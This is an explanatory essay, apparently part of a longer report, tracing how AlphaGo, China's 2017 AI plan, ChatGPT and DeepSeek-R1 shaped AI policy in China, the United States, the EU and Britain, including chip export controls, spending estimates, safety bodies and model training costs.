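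The plan's omission of AlphaGo is weaker evidence against the program's influence than it looks. The government had just blocked video of its champion losing to an American-owned program, so it was very unlikely to mention the defeat in an official document. The professors' testimony, Deng's proposals and the military workshop all suggest that AlphaGo had some effect on how officials thought in 2016, and it would be odd if an audience of 280 million had no effect on the politics of AI.

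AlphaGo's most plausible effect was to raise AI's rank among the government's priorities. Before the match, AI was one item inside Internet Plus. By early 2017 it was a megaproject with substantial funding, and Premier Li Keqiang had mentioned it for the first time in the government's annual work report. Other causes are possible, and the July 2016 list shows that the change was not immediate. But Pan, Deng, the technology companies and the science ministry were all trying to move AI up the agenda, and a famous result that officials understood must have made their job easier by helping to open what Kingdon calls a policy window.

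AlphaGo's effect on the plan's date is harder to estimate. It may have brought a national plan forward by a year or more if Pan's study began after March 2016, or perhaps saved a few months of persuasion if the study was already running. By the summer of 2017 the work was so advanced that Ke Jie's defeat could have changed little except the plan's publicity, especially abroad, where it gave reporters a vivid explanation for a long bureaucratic document.

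The plan contains no budget, so it doesn't show whether new money followed. Megaproject status did bring funding, but Ding notes that critics suspect megaprojects often repackage programmes that ministries are already running.

A dated proposal from Pan's academy would do much to settle the matter. If the leadership received it before 9 March 2016, when Lee Sedol played his first game against AlphaGo, the match could at most have helped along a plan already under way. If they received it that April or May, the two professors' account would be much stronger.

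## How Washington reacted to China's plan

The people who drafted China's 2017 plan justified it by pointing to the AI strategies of other developed countries. Within four months, prominent Americans were using the Chinese plan to argue that the United States needed a better AI strategy.

Some of the argument had already appeared in the first news coverage. In July 2017 Axios wrote that China apparently intended to spend "much, much more" on AI research than the United States, though it acknowledged that no comprehensive numbers existed. It also noted that President Trump wanted to cut government spending on science.

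Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, treated the plan's targets as a forecast. "By 2025, they will be better than us," he said that November, according to Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017). The plan's target for 2025 was to lead the world in only some technologies and applications. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published the same mistake a month later in its commentary *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017), which said China had announced it would lead the world in AI by 2025.

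Robert Work, who had left the post of deputy defence secretary that summer, told Breaking Defense that he wanted the federal government to respond at its highest levels, as it had after Sputnik in 1957. Schmidt's speech made Work think of Khrushchev banging his shoe at the United Nations, according to the site's article, *Our Artificial Intelligence 'Sputnik Moment' Is Now* (Clark, 2017). Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that a sponsored article in The Atlantic by Booz Allen, a defence contractor, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, described a contest at least as consequential as the space race.

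The plan was an odd thing to compare to Sputnik, because it set targets and did not demonstrate any new capability. In August 1957, Americans had mostly ignored the Soviet Union's announcement of a missile it had already built. China's announcement got more attention partly because people like Work and Schmidt already wanted the U.S. government to do more about AI.

Some China specialists were calmer. In New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018), two analysts complained of "unfounded reports" that China had overtaken the United States. They thought the Chinese government was following its private companies. In November 2017, officials named Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to an AI "national team" and assigned each company work it was already doing. The analysts also noted that earlier national pushes on big data and the "internet of things" had petered out.

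### The Pentagon, the White House and a commission

The Pentagon's best-known AI project is older than the Chinese plan. Work himself set up Project Maven in April 2017 to have software search drone video for people and vehicles, at first for the campaign against Islamic State. The Pentagon created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in June 2018 to spread AI through the armed services. In February 2019 it released a summary of its AI strategy, which cited military investment by both China and Russia.

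Trump launched the American AI Initiative by executive order in February 2019, telling agencies to give AI priority in their research budgets. The South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought* says that Jim Mattis, the defence secretary, had reportedly sent Trump a memo some months earlier suggesting a national strategy to keep pace with China. The order doesn't name China and came with no new money. If the Chinese plan influenced the order, it did so through the advice Trump received.

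The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) is a much clearer case. Congress created it in a 2018 defence law to study global competition, research, risks and ethics, according to a summary by the law firm McGuireWoods. Schmidt and Work, who had raised the alarm in 2017, became its chair and vice chair. The other members included the heads of Oracle and of Amazon's cloud business.

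Fortune (2019) counted more than 50 mentions of China in the commission's interim report of November 2019. The commissioners also warned that federal research funding had returned to "pre-Sputnik levels", a phrase quoted in Nextgov's *Government Needs Investment, Cooperation on AI* (2019). In their final report, which ran to 756 pages and came out in March 2021, they asked the government to:

- double non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026
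- spend at least $8 billion a year on defence AI research, a figure reported by Defense One (2021)
- set up a Technology Competitiveness Council under the vice-president
- keep American chipmaking at least two generations ahead of China's
- work with the Netherlands and Japan to deny China advanced chipmaking machines
- hold regular high-level talks with China on emerging technologies

Civilian agencies planned to spend nearly $1 billion on AI research in fiscal 2020. To reach the $32 billion the commission requested, that spending would have to double roughly five times in a row.

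NSCAI's *Final Report* opens by denying that the contest over AI resembles the space race to the moon, but a few pages later it asks Congress for a "National Defense Education Act II". NSCAI's *Chapter 9* credits "a constellation of AI plans" with guiding China's fast progress. The Washington Times (2021) quotes the commissioners' warning about China's ambition to become the world's AI leader "within a decade", which matches the 2030 target in the State Council's plan. The commissioners also worried about Russian disinformation, cyberattacks and U.S. dependence on chips from Taiwan.

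Congress and the executive branch adopted some of the commission's interim recommendations in the defence law for fiscal 2021, but funding grew more slowly than the commission wanted. Transformer puts the Pentagon's AI budget request at roughly $800 million in 2021 and $1.8 billion in 2024. Agencies define AI spending differently, but by this count the 2024 request was still less than a quarter of the $8 billion the commission sought.

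### What China was actually spending

Many of the calls for urgency were about money. In July 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, an air force general, estimated that China's total spending on AI systems was $12 billion in 2017 and would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. She did not publish a method or say that the figures covered only government money or only research. Commentators still compared them with the Pentagon's research budget.

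Gregory Allen made four trips to China in late 2018 to meet officials and executives. In CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), he wrote that Chinese government spending on AI was "clearly in the tens of billions of dollars". The only figures he gave were pledges by two regional governments of 100 billion yuan (about $14.7 billion) each. The NSCAI's interim report said that China was investing more in AI than the United States.

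A month after the interim report, two researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, tried to measure the spending. *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019) starts from the Chinese finance ministry's accounts for 2018. These give totals for research but don't show how much went to AI, so the researchers estimated AI's share from programmes that publish descriptions of their projects.

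For basic research, they used grants from China's main science foundation. AI made up 3.1 percent of the funding according to a keyword search, but 1.2 percent according to the foundation's own statistics. For applied research and development, they reviewed funding calls covering 594 sub-projects. Only 22 clearly concerned AI or its methods, but including robotics and "smart" systems raised the number to 85. The defence figure was closer to guesswork. They presumed that at least some of the science spending the ministry left unexplained was military, and they counted all of it to get a ceiling, though they thought it highly unlikely that all of it was military. They then assumed that about 60 percent of it went to research and development and that AI's share was about the same as in civilian research and development.

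| Type of research | Total spending, 2018 | Estimated AI share | Estimated AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 64.9 billion yuan | 1–3% | 0.65–2 billion yuan |
| Applied research and development | 371.8 billion yuan | 3–10% | 11–37 billion yuan |
| Defence | up to 185 billion yuan | 1–10% | 1.8–19 billion yuan |
| All | | | 13.5–57.5 billion yuan ($2.0–8.4 billion) |

Acharya and Arnold had very low confidence in the exact total, but moderate to high confidence that China was not spending tens of billions of dollars a year. A rough check supports them, since $20 billion, or 138 billion yuan at their exchange rate, would have been more than a fifth of all the research spending in the table. The U.S. government planned to spend about $5 billion on AI in fiscal 2020, including $4 billion at the Pentagon, so the two governments were spending on a similar scale.

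The defence estimate of $70 billion is the most likely to be wrong. According to the South China Morning Post, CSET later studied more than 18,300 public contracts and concluded that the Chinese military could be spending as much on AI as the American military, or more. Even then, any Chinese lead would be much smaller than the $70 billion estimate implies.

Claims of a huge Chinese lead often included guidance funds. A central or local government starts such a fund with some of its own money, then seeks much larger sums from private investors and state companies. The announced size is therefore mostly money that officials hope others will contribute. CSET found that by early 2020 officials had set up 1,741 of these funds, for all kinds of industry, and had raised 4.76 trillion yuan toward a combined target of 11 trillion.

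Spending the money was also difficult. Wei, Ang and Jia found in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* that by 2021 only 26 percent of the funds had met their targets and only 34 percent had made even one investment. Good private partners could raise money elsewhere, and poorer provinces had few start-ups worth backing. Local leaders won credit for announcing a fund and then moved to other posts, and their successors preferred to start new funds. The national semiconductor fund was one exception, raising 139 billion yuan in its first phase against a target of 120 billion.

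Acharya and Arnold identified 48 funds that might plausibly invest in AI, with targets totalling $628 billion. They estimated that if the funds had raised a third of that and invested a fifth of what they raised each year, they would have invested about $40 billion across all technologies in 2018. AI would have received $2–8 billion of this at most, and companies would have spent only part of that on research.

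As with the missile gap, Americans had mistaken what a rival said it wanted for what it already had. This time, researchers could use public budget documents to correct the error within a year and a half.

The correction had little visible effect on policy. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, sat on the NSCAI, which still asked for $32 billion in 2021. However, the commission's executive summary bases its argument on China's talent, ambition and progress rather than on a figure for Chinese spending, so a smaller Chinese budget would not disprove it.

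### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and to the equipment for making advanced chips. The rules also stopped Americans from supporting advanced chipmaking in China and covered foreign-made products that used American technology, according to the online book chapter *High Technology Competition*. Without that last provision the controls would have had a large gap, because Nvidia designs its chips in California but has them made in Taiwan.

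The Commerce Department said China could use the chips to develop weapons, including nuclear ones, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. Allen (2023), by then at CSIS, describes the aim as choking off China's access to the future of military AI and calls the rules a reversal of nearly three decades of American policy. Earlier restrictions had mostly targeted particular buyers or uses, but many of the new ones applied to China as a whole. One argument for covering the whole country was that the Chinese government deliberately connects civilian and military research, so a chip for a private company might end up helping the army. *China's Pursuit of Dominance in Computing, Robotics, and Biotechnology* (2017), a chapter of a U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission report to Congress, had already raised that concern about American technology in general.

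The controls went beyond what the NSCAI had recommended. NSCAI's *Chapter 14* supported limits on chipmaking machines, but for AI chips it called only for reporting requirements and controls to prevent human rights violations. Three weeks before the controls came out, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible. He was speaking at an event of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a private group that Schmidt had founded as the NSCAI closed.

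Transformer, citing a report in WIRED, traces much of the work on the controls to Matheny and two White House officials, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. They belonged to a group who had overlapped at CSET and in the White House science office. The NSCAI and the administration therefore shared personnel as well as ideas, though this doesn't show that the commission's report caused the controls.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, almost eight weeks after the controls, so it did not prompt them. Specialists had been following large language models since at least 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3. Transformer suggests that fear of a rival reaching AGI first partly drove Biden's policy, but most of its evidence for that fear dates from after ChatGPT's release.

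### Reaction to the plan or part of a wider rivalry

These events may form a chain in which AlphaGo alarmed China, China's plan alarmed the United States, and the United States cut off China's chips. The roles of the people involved provide some support for this. Schmidt and Work cited the plan in 2017 and later led the commission, and a member of the commission helped develop the chip controls.

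The United States had many quarrels with China besides its AI plan. In June 2018 the White House (2018) published a long complaint about Chinese "economic aggression", in which AI was only one concern among tariffs, subsidies and the acquisition of foreign technology. The 2018 defence law that created the NSCAI also contained new powers over exports and foreign investment, but officials were slow to use them. The law told the Commerce Department to identify emerging and foundational technologies that needed controls, and according to the NSCAI the department had not identified any by early 2021. Washington would probably have moved faster if it had seen the Chinese plan as an emergency.

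Other restrictions had separate causes. In October 2019 Washington blacklisted eight Chinese AI companies over the treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. From that year, Chinese buyers also could not buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

Without China's AI plan, the NSCAI would probably have had a weaker case and might not have existed in the same form. The chip controls are harder to connect to the plan, because a government worried about Chinese military power would have had a reason to restrict advanced chips even without it. But the plan and the commission helped persuade officials that AI was an important military use of those chips, which probably affected which products they restricted.

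Each government reacted to the other, but often to measures that had little to do with AI. In April 2018 the United States banned its companies from selling parts to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms manufacturer that had violated sanctions on Iran and North Korea. ZTE soon faced bankruptcy. That November Tan Tieniu, a senior official at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told Chinese legislators that the ban showed why China needed its own chips and basic software. According to CNAS, China already had this goal, and the ban made it more urgent.

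Something similar happened with chipmaking equipment. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* notes that China wanted to end its dependence on foreign equipment long before the United States expanded its controls. But CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that the controls greatly accelerated this effort, because Chinese chipmakers stopped trusting American suppliers and began replacing them with Chinese and other foreign ones.

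## ChatGPT and the government response of 2023

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. By the end of 2023 the United States, Britain, the European Union and China had all written rules or set up safety bodies for the kind of AI behind it, and several governments had started paying for models and computers of their own. ChatGPT wasn't a Sputnik moment for Washington, because no rival state had built it. Other governments had more reason to feel they had fallen behind, yet they too spent much of 2023 on safety.

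### What officials learned from a chatbot

ChatGPT was built on a technique engineers already knew. Like GPT-3 before it, it runs on a large language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. In early 2022 OpenAI published its method for making such models follow instructions, which relies on people ranking the model's answers. That November it released ChatGPT on a free website where anyone could type a question. By January 2023 an estimated 100 million people were using it every month, according to the legal study *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024).

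ChatGPT changed access more than capability. Anyone could try it in five minutes, including ministers, fraudsters and schoolchildren. Politicians who hadn't followed the field learned what was possible, while specialists learned that millions of people could now do any harm a language model made possible. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked in the White House science office until mid-2022, said that ChatGPT served to "democratize the fear".

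President Biden saw ChatGPT demonstrated in early April 2023, when an aide in the Oval Office asked it to summarise a Supreme Court case about the Delaware River and turn it into a Bruce Springsteen song. Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, later said that he then asked his staff to address the risks of AI, and that this led to the executive order he signed in October (Business Insider, 2024). But Diamond writes in *From ChatGPT to executive orders*, a CNN report from June 2023, that AI had already been a clear priority in the West Wing for weeks before the session. Diamond's account is probably more accurate, since he wrote it only about two months after the session.

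Biden's staff have mentioned other influences. Fortune (2023) reports that he watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and that his deputy chief of staff said it gave him "plenty more to worry about". The film reached cinemas in July, after officials had started preparing executive orders, so it can only have added to a worry he already had.

### The American order

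Much of Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, extended work that predated ChatGPT. In October 2022 the White House had published a 73-page Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which had no legal force. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had been writing a framework for managing AI risks since 2021 and issued it in January 2023. The order cites both documents.

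*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an executive order printed in the Federal Register, placed new duties on developers of the largest models. Section 4.2 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry. It required companies to report to the government their plans to train such models, their protections against theft of the models, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

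These duties applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them. At full speed, a cluster of that size would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, at roughly a fifth of that threshold, so the rule was probably aimed entirely at future models.

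The order also addressed competition with other countries, saying that the speed of progress compelled the United States "to lead in this moment". It told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. Such rules would have shown officials some of the computing power that Chinese companies could rent in place of the chips they could no longer buy. But the order also promised to promote safety principles with other countries, "including our competitors".

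ChatGPT's main effect in Washington was to draw officials' attention to AI. Diamond reports that people who had advised the White House had worried that it was neglecting the subject, and that by June senior officials were meeting on AI two or three times a week. Some of the change came from Jeff Zients, who had a background in technology and became chief of staff in February. The Biden administration would probably have issued some kind of order on AI anyway, most likely about discrimination and the government's own use of AI. The reporting duties seem less likely to have come about without the events of 2023.

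### The EU AI Act before and after

The EU AI Act is the clearest test of what ChatGPT changed, because the European Commission, the EU's executive, had written a complete draft by April 2021, before ChatGPT's release. The draft sorted AI systems by how people used them, with strict rules for software that screens job applicants but not for spam filters. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme because they can do both jobs and thousands of others.

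*ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) argues that the popular account, in which ChatGPT took the Act's negotiators by surprise, is incomplete. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit where Uuk works, pointed out the draft's gap on general-purpose AI in August 2021, as did others. That November, Slovenia, then chairing the Council, where the member governments negotiate, suggested separate treatment for general-purpose AI, and France developed the idea in 2022. Uuk helped to shape these provisions and has an interest in presenting them as foresight, but the Council did take up the issue before ChatGPT's release, which supports his account.

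The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, correctly dates the Council's proposal to "just after the launch of ChatGPT", but six days is too short for twenty-seven governments to negotiate a common text. The text was also cautious. According to *Council of EU: General Approach on AI Act* (2022), the Council's press release, some of the rules for high-risk systems would apply to general-purpose AI, but only after a consultation, an impact assessment and a further legal act specifying how.

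The European Parliament went much further in June 2023, adding separate duties for developers of foundation models, the large models on which other products are built. Gstrein and colleagues call Parliament's version the first draft to take full account of general-purpose AI. An Associated Press report in Newsday attributes the change to the boom in generative AI, which produces text or images, and to fears that it could help people launch cyberattacks or create bioweapons.

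Some governments then tried to remove the duties. At a meeting on 10 November 2023, France and Germany asked for the planned approach to foundation models to be withdrawn, and the Parliament's negotiators walked out. IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* connects the request to the worries of European start-ups such as France's Mistral. Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, likewise say that the two governments, with Italy's support, wanted to spare their own AI companies. The negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December, after a 36-hour session.

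Under the final law, every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers must also document the model and share information about it with companies that build on it, though those offering free, open-source models are largely exempt. Providers of the most capable models, open or closed, must test them for dangerous behaviour, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattack. A model falls into this group by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

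The EU would almost certainly still have passed an AI Act without ChatGPT, probably with some provision for general-purpose models. The extra duties on the most capable of these models are mostly due to ChatGPT. It does not seem to have sped up the law, and the dispute over foundation models nearly caused the negotiations to fail in their last month.

### Britain's taskforce and the Bletchley summit

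The British government changed the purpose of its new Foundation Model Taskforce within eight weeks. On 24 April 2023 it gave the taskforce £100 million. The government's announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, describes the aim as "sovereign capabilities" and wide adoption of safe and reliable models. The money was for infrastructure and for buying AI for public services. The announcement mentions safety throughout, but mostly as a way to help Britain compete.

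On 18 June the government named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as the taskforce's chair. The taskforce still had a budget of £100 million, but its emphasis had changed. The government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, said a key focus in the coming months would be safety research ahead of a global summit in Britain that autumn.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced its own. The summit and the institutes had no real precursor, so they are among the measures that the events of 2023 did most to bring about.

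### The G7 and China

The leaders of the G7, seven rich democracies, started the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023. On 30 October, the day Biden signed his executive order on AI, they published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The process built on AI principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had adopted in 2019.

China already had the most directly relevant rules. It had regulated recommendation algorithms since March 2022. On 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT appeared, its regulators issued rules on "deep synthesis", their term for media that AI generates or alters. They published draft rules on generative AI the following April, and the final version, the Interim Measures, took effect on 15 August 2023. Providers had to keep output in line with "core socialist values", and services able to sway public opinion needed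 a security assessment. The final version was milder than the draft, as it exempted research and services not offered to the public and encouraged domestic work on algorithms and chips. ChatGPT therefore led China to add to a series of rules it had already begun, and regulators were trying to control chatbots without holding back the companies that made them.

### The first national model programmes

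The wish for sovereign AI, meaning models and computing capacity that a state can use without another state's permission, grew over the same months. These were the main early commitments:

| Government | Date | Commitment | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | March 2023 | about £900 million ($1.1 billion) for a supercomputer and a computing service for AI research | review of computing needs, begun June 2022 |
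| Britain | April 2023 | £100 million ($125 million) for the taskforce | none of the same kind |
| United Arab Emirates | May 2023 | release of Falcon, a model from a state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi | Noor, an Arabic model from the same institute, April 2022 |
| France | June 2023 | €500 million ($540 million) for AI research clusters and "champions" | national AI strategy, 2018 |
| Japan | June 2023 | up to 6.8 billion yen ($48 million) to help a Japanese cloud company buy AI chips | Fugaku, a national supercomputer |
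| India | March 2024 | 103.7 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years for computing, models and start-ups | national strategy paper, 2018 |

Most of these governments had been working on AI before ChatGPT. The best documented case is Britain's largest sum, £900 million. The UK government launched its *Future of Compute Review* (2022) more than five months before ChatGPT came out. In March 2023, the reviewers reported that the country's most powerful computer ranked only 28th in the world. The budget text reproduced by HPC-UK (2023) presents the £900 million as a response to two of their recommendations. ChatGPT may have helped persuade the Treasury to approve the money, but it didn't prompt the request. An international group of researchers had also trained BLOOM, an open language model, on a public supercomputer near Paris before ChatGPT existed.

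The sums were also small for what they were meant to achieve. In January 2023 Microsoft reportedly agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, several times the total public money in the table. Governments promised much more in 2025, after DeepSeek released its model.

The programmes show that one shock can produce both caution and competition, sometimes in the same office. France paid for national champions and then fought the European rules that might have burdened them. Britain founded a body to catch up in AI and used it to study the technology's dangers. A demonstration that makes AI look powerful gives a government reasons to be cautious and to compete, and the technology doesn't determine which it will choose.

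### A survey before and after

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) is a rare study that asked officials the same questions before and after ChatGPT's release. CivicPulse, a non-profit that polls American officials, drew random samples of elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. It collected 524 complete responses in May and June 2022 and 504 a year later.

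| "AI should be regulated by the government" | Agreed, 2022 | Agreed, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

The overall rise is too large to be sampling noise, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for party, age, education and other differences. The 2023 sample contained slightly more Republicans, which should have lowered support. Support appeared to rise more among Republicans, but this is less certain because the difference between the parties' changes was not statistically significant.

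Hatz and colleagues found no significant change in support for any specific policy, from antitrust law to a tax on robots, or in what officials expected AI to do to jobs, surveillance or democracy between 2025 and 2050. The policy result is weak because each official saw only five of the fifteen proposals, leaving about 170 answers per proposal each year. A simple comparison of two groups that size would need a gap of around 11 percentage points to reach significance. More officials answered each question about AI's effects, so the lack of change there is more believable. Negative views of AI's overall impact up to 2100 did rise, from 35 to 55 percent, but the researchers were also using that question for an experiment.

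If officials wanted more regulation but did not expect very different harms, ChatGPT may have made an existing concern feel more urgent. ChatGPT would then be what Kingdon called a focusing event.

The survey can't show that ChatGPT was responsible for the whole rise. Between the two waves, OpenAI released GPT-4, Microsoft and Google launched their own chatbots, and image generators spread. The second wave also coincided with Senate hearings and a public statement about human extinction. The survey had no comparison group of officials who were unaware of these events, and CivicPulse polled different people each year, so nobody knows how many officials changed their minds. Town councillors also don't decide federal policy, and more than half of those polled thought their local government was unlikely to face decisions about AI in the next few years.

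### Why safety came first

The release of ChatGPT better explains why leaders thought about AI in 2023 than why so many of them chose to focus on safety. The British taskforce, for example, changed its emphasis between April and June, when OpenAI released no major new model. But a series of warnings about AI appeared that spring. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google at the start of May to speak freely about the dangers. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

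Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note that Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, repeated the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament in September 2023. They regret the influence of such warnings because they consider many academic claims about runaway AI speculative, but their example is good evidence of that influence. The warnings affected what governments discussed more than how they responded, and no government imposed a pause.

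Critics give more weight to the companies' influence. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that AI executives talk about future catastrophe to seem indispensable and to distract from present harms, such as the surveillance of warehouse workers. He also points to British taskforce members with links to effective altruism, a movement that funds much of the research on AI risk. The American order partly supports his argument, because its strongest requirements applied only above a very high computing threshold.

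But those duties fell on the leading companies and spared their smaller competitors, which would be odd if the leaders had written the rules to protect their position. Companies also lobbied in different directions. Diamond reports that most leading American companies were asking for regulation, with different proposals and motives, while Mistral and its allies were trying to weaken it in Brussels. Industry influence is easier to see in the measures that stayed voluntary, such as the G7 code and the testing promises seven companies made to the White House in July 2023.

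The warnings are hard to separate from the lobbying. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the extinction statement. Six days before it came out, he and the heads of the AI developers Google DeepMind and Anthropic had met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The institute behind the pause letter had been asking for changes to the AI Act since 2021, so it had proposals ready when politicians started to listen. Most plausibly, ChatGPT opened a policy window, and the experts, campaigners and companies who already worried about advanced AI were the best prepared to use it.

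### What is left in late 2026

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending its reporting duties. NIST's safety institute continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some tasks in a June 2026 order, issued after Claude Mythos, resemble tasks in the revoked order.

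The European rules have lasted better, because they are law. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, though models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order them off the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. It is uncertain whether the Commission has enough staff to do this. Its AI Office has more than 125 staff, according to Uuk, but Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that only 36 people work in the unit that evaluates models.

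The rules for high-risk uses, the core of the 2021 proposal, have fared worse than the part of the Act that ChatGPT inspired. The European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2025), updated in October 2026, shows that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late.

Britain's institute, which was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, has continued through two changes of prime minister. It tests leading models before their release, advises allied governments and has over 100 technical staff, but it still has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. The G7 code remains voluntary, although since February 2025 developers have been able to file public reports on how they follow it. China has added rules on labelling AI-generated content, which took effect in September 2025.

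Britain's funding for computing was less secure than its safety body. In August 2024 a new Labour government shelved the big supercomputer planned for Edinburgh, saying its predecessors had never set aside the funds. It revived the project in June 2025 with up to £750 million.

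## DeepSeek-R1 and the dispute over US chip export controls

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company based in Hangzhou, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to the White House. A week later, the chip designer Nvidia lost about $600 billion of its market value in one day, and prominent Americans were comparing R1 to Sputnik. The US government had restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022 to hold the country back, so R1 looked like a test of that policy. Both critics and defenders of the policy thought R1 had proved them right.

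### What R1 matched

R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model in September 2024 with a preview of o1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek started from V3, a general-purpose model it had released in December 2024, and trained it further on questions whose answers a program could check. The model tried each question 16 times, and training reinforced the attempts that scored better than the group's average. In an experimental version called R1-Zero, this training raised the score on the AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American school pupils, from 15.6 to 77.9 percent without any human examples of reasoning.

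The researchers compared R1 with the December 2024 version of o1. They took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China.

| Test | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Codeforces (contest programming, rating) | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 42.0% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
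| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider Polyglot (editing code) | 49.6% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 24.9% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 and o1 were about equally good at mathematics and contest programming. R1's lead of 0.6 percentage points on the AIME, which has 30 questions a year, was about a fifth of one question. OpenAI's model was better at science and code editing, and much better at recalling facts. OpenAI had also announced a stronger successor, o3, a month before R1 appeared, but hadn't yet released it. DeepSeek had nearly caught up with the best reasoning model available to the public about four months after OpenAI had shown that such models worked.

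R1's price was more startling than its scores. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, according to S&P Global. Anyone could also download R1 and run it on their own machines.

### What the $6 million paid for

The training cost that people quoted in January, about $5.6 million, came from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and covered only V3, the earlier model. The following September, when the journal Nature printed a revised version of the R1 paper, DeepSeek published the cost of turning V3 into R1.

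| Stage | Hours of H800 chip time | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training run | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| V3: later stages | 124,000 | $0.25 million |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $0.20 million |
| R1, including preparation of data | 46,000 | $0.09 million |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5.87 million |

The figure of 2.66 million chip-hours is believable. Training a model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token of training text. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the level at which the EU's strictest duties begin. Spread over 2.66 million hours, that is about 340 trillion operations a second per chip, well within what an H800 can do. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses its own formulas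 and gets a similar 2.5 million hours.

The dollar figure is more misleading. It is an assumed rental cost for the chips during the final training runs, and DeepSeek stated plainly that it excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the chips. Gregory Allen of CSIS told a House committee that it was unfair to compare the figure with the hundreds of millions of dollars that American firms needed.

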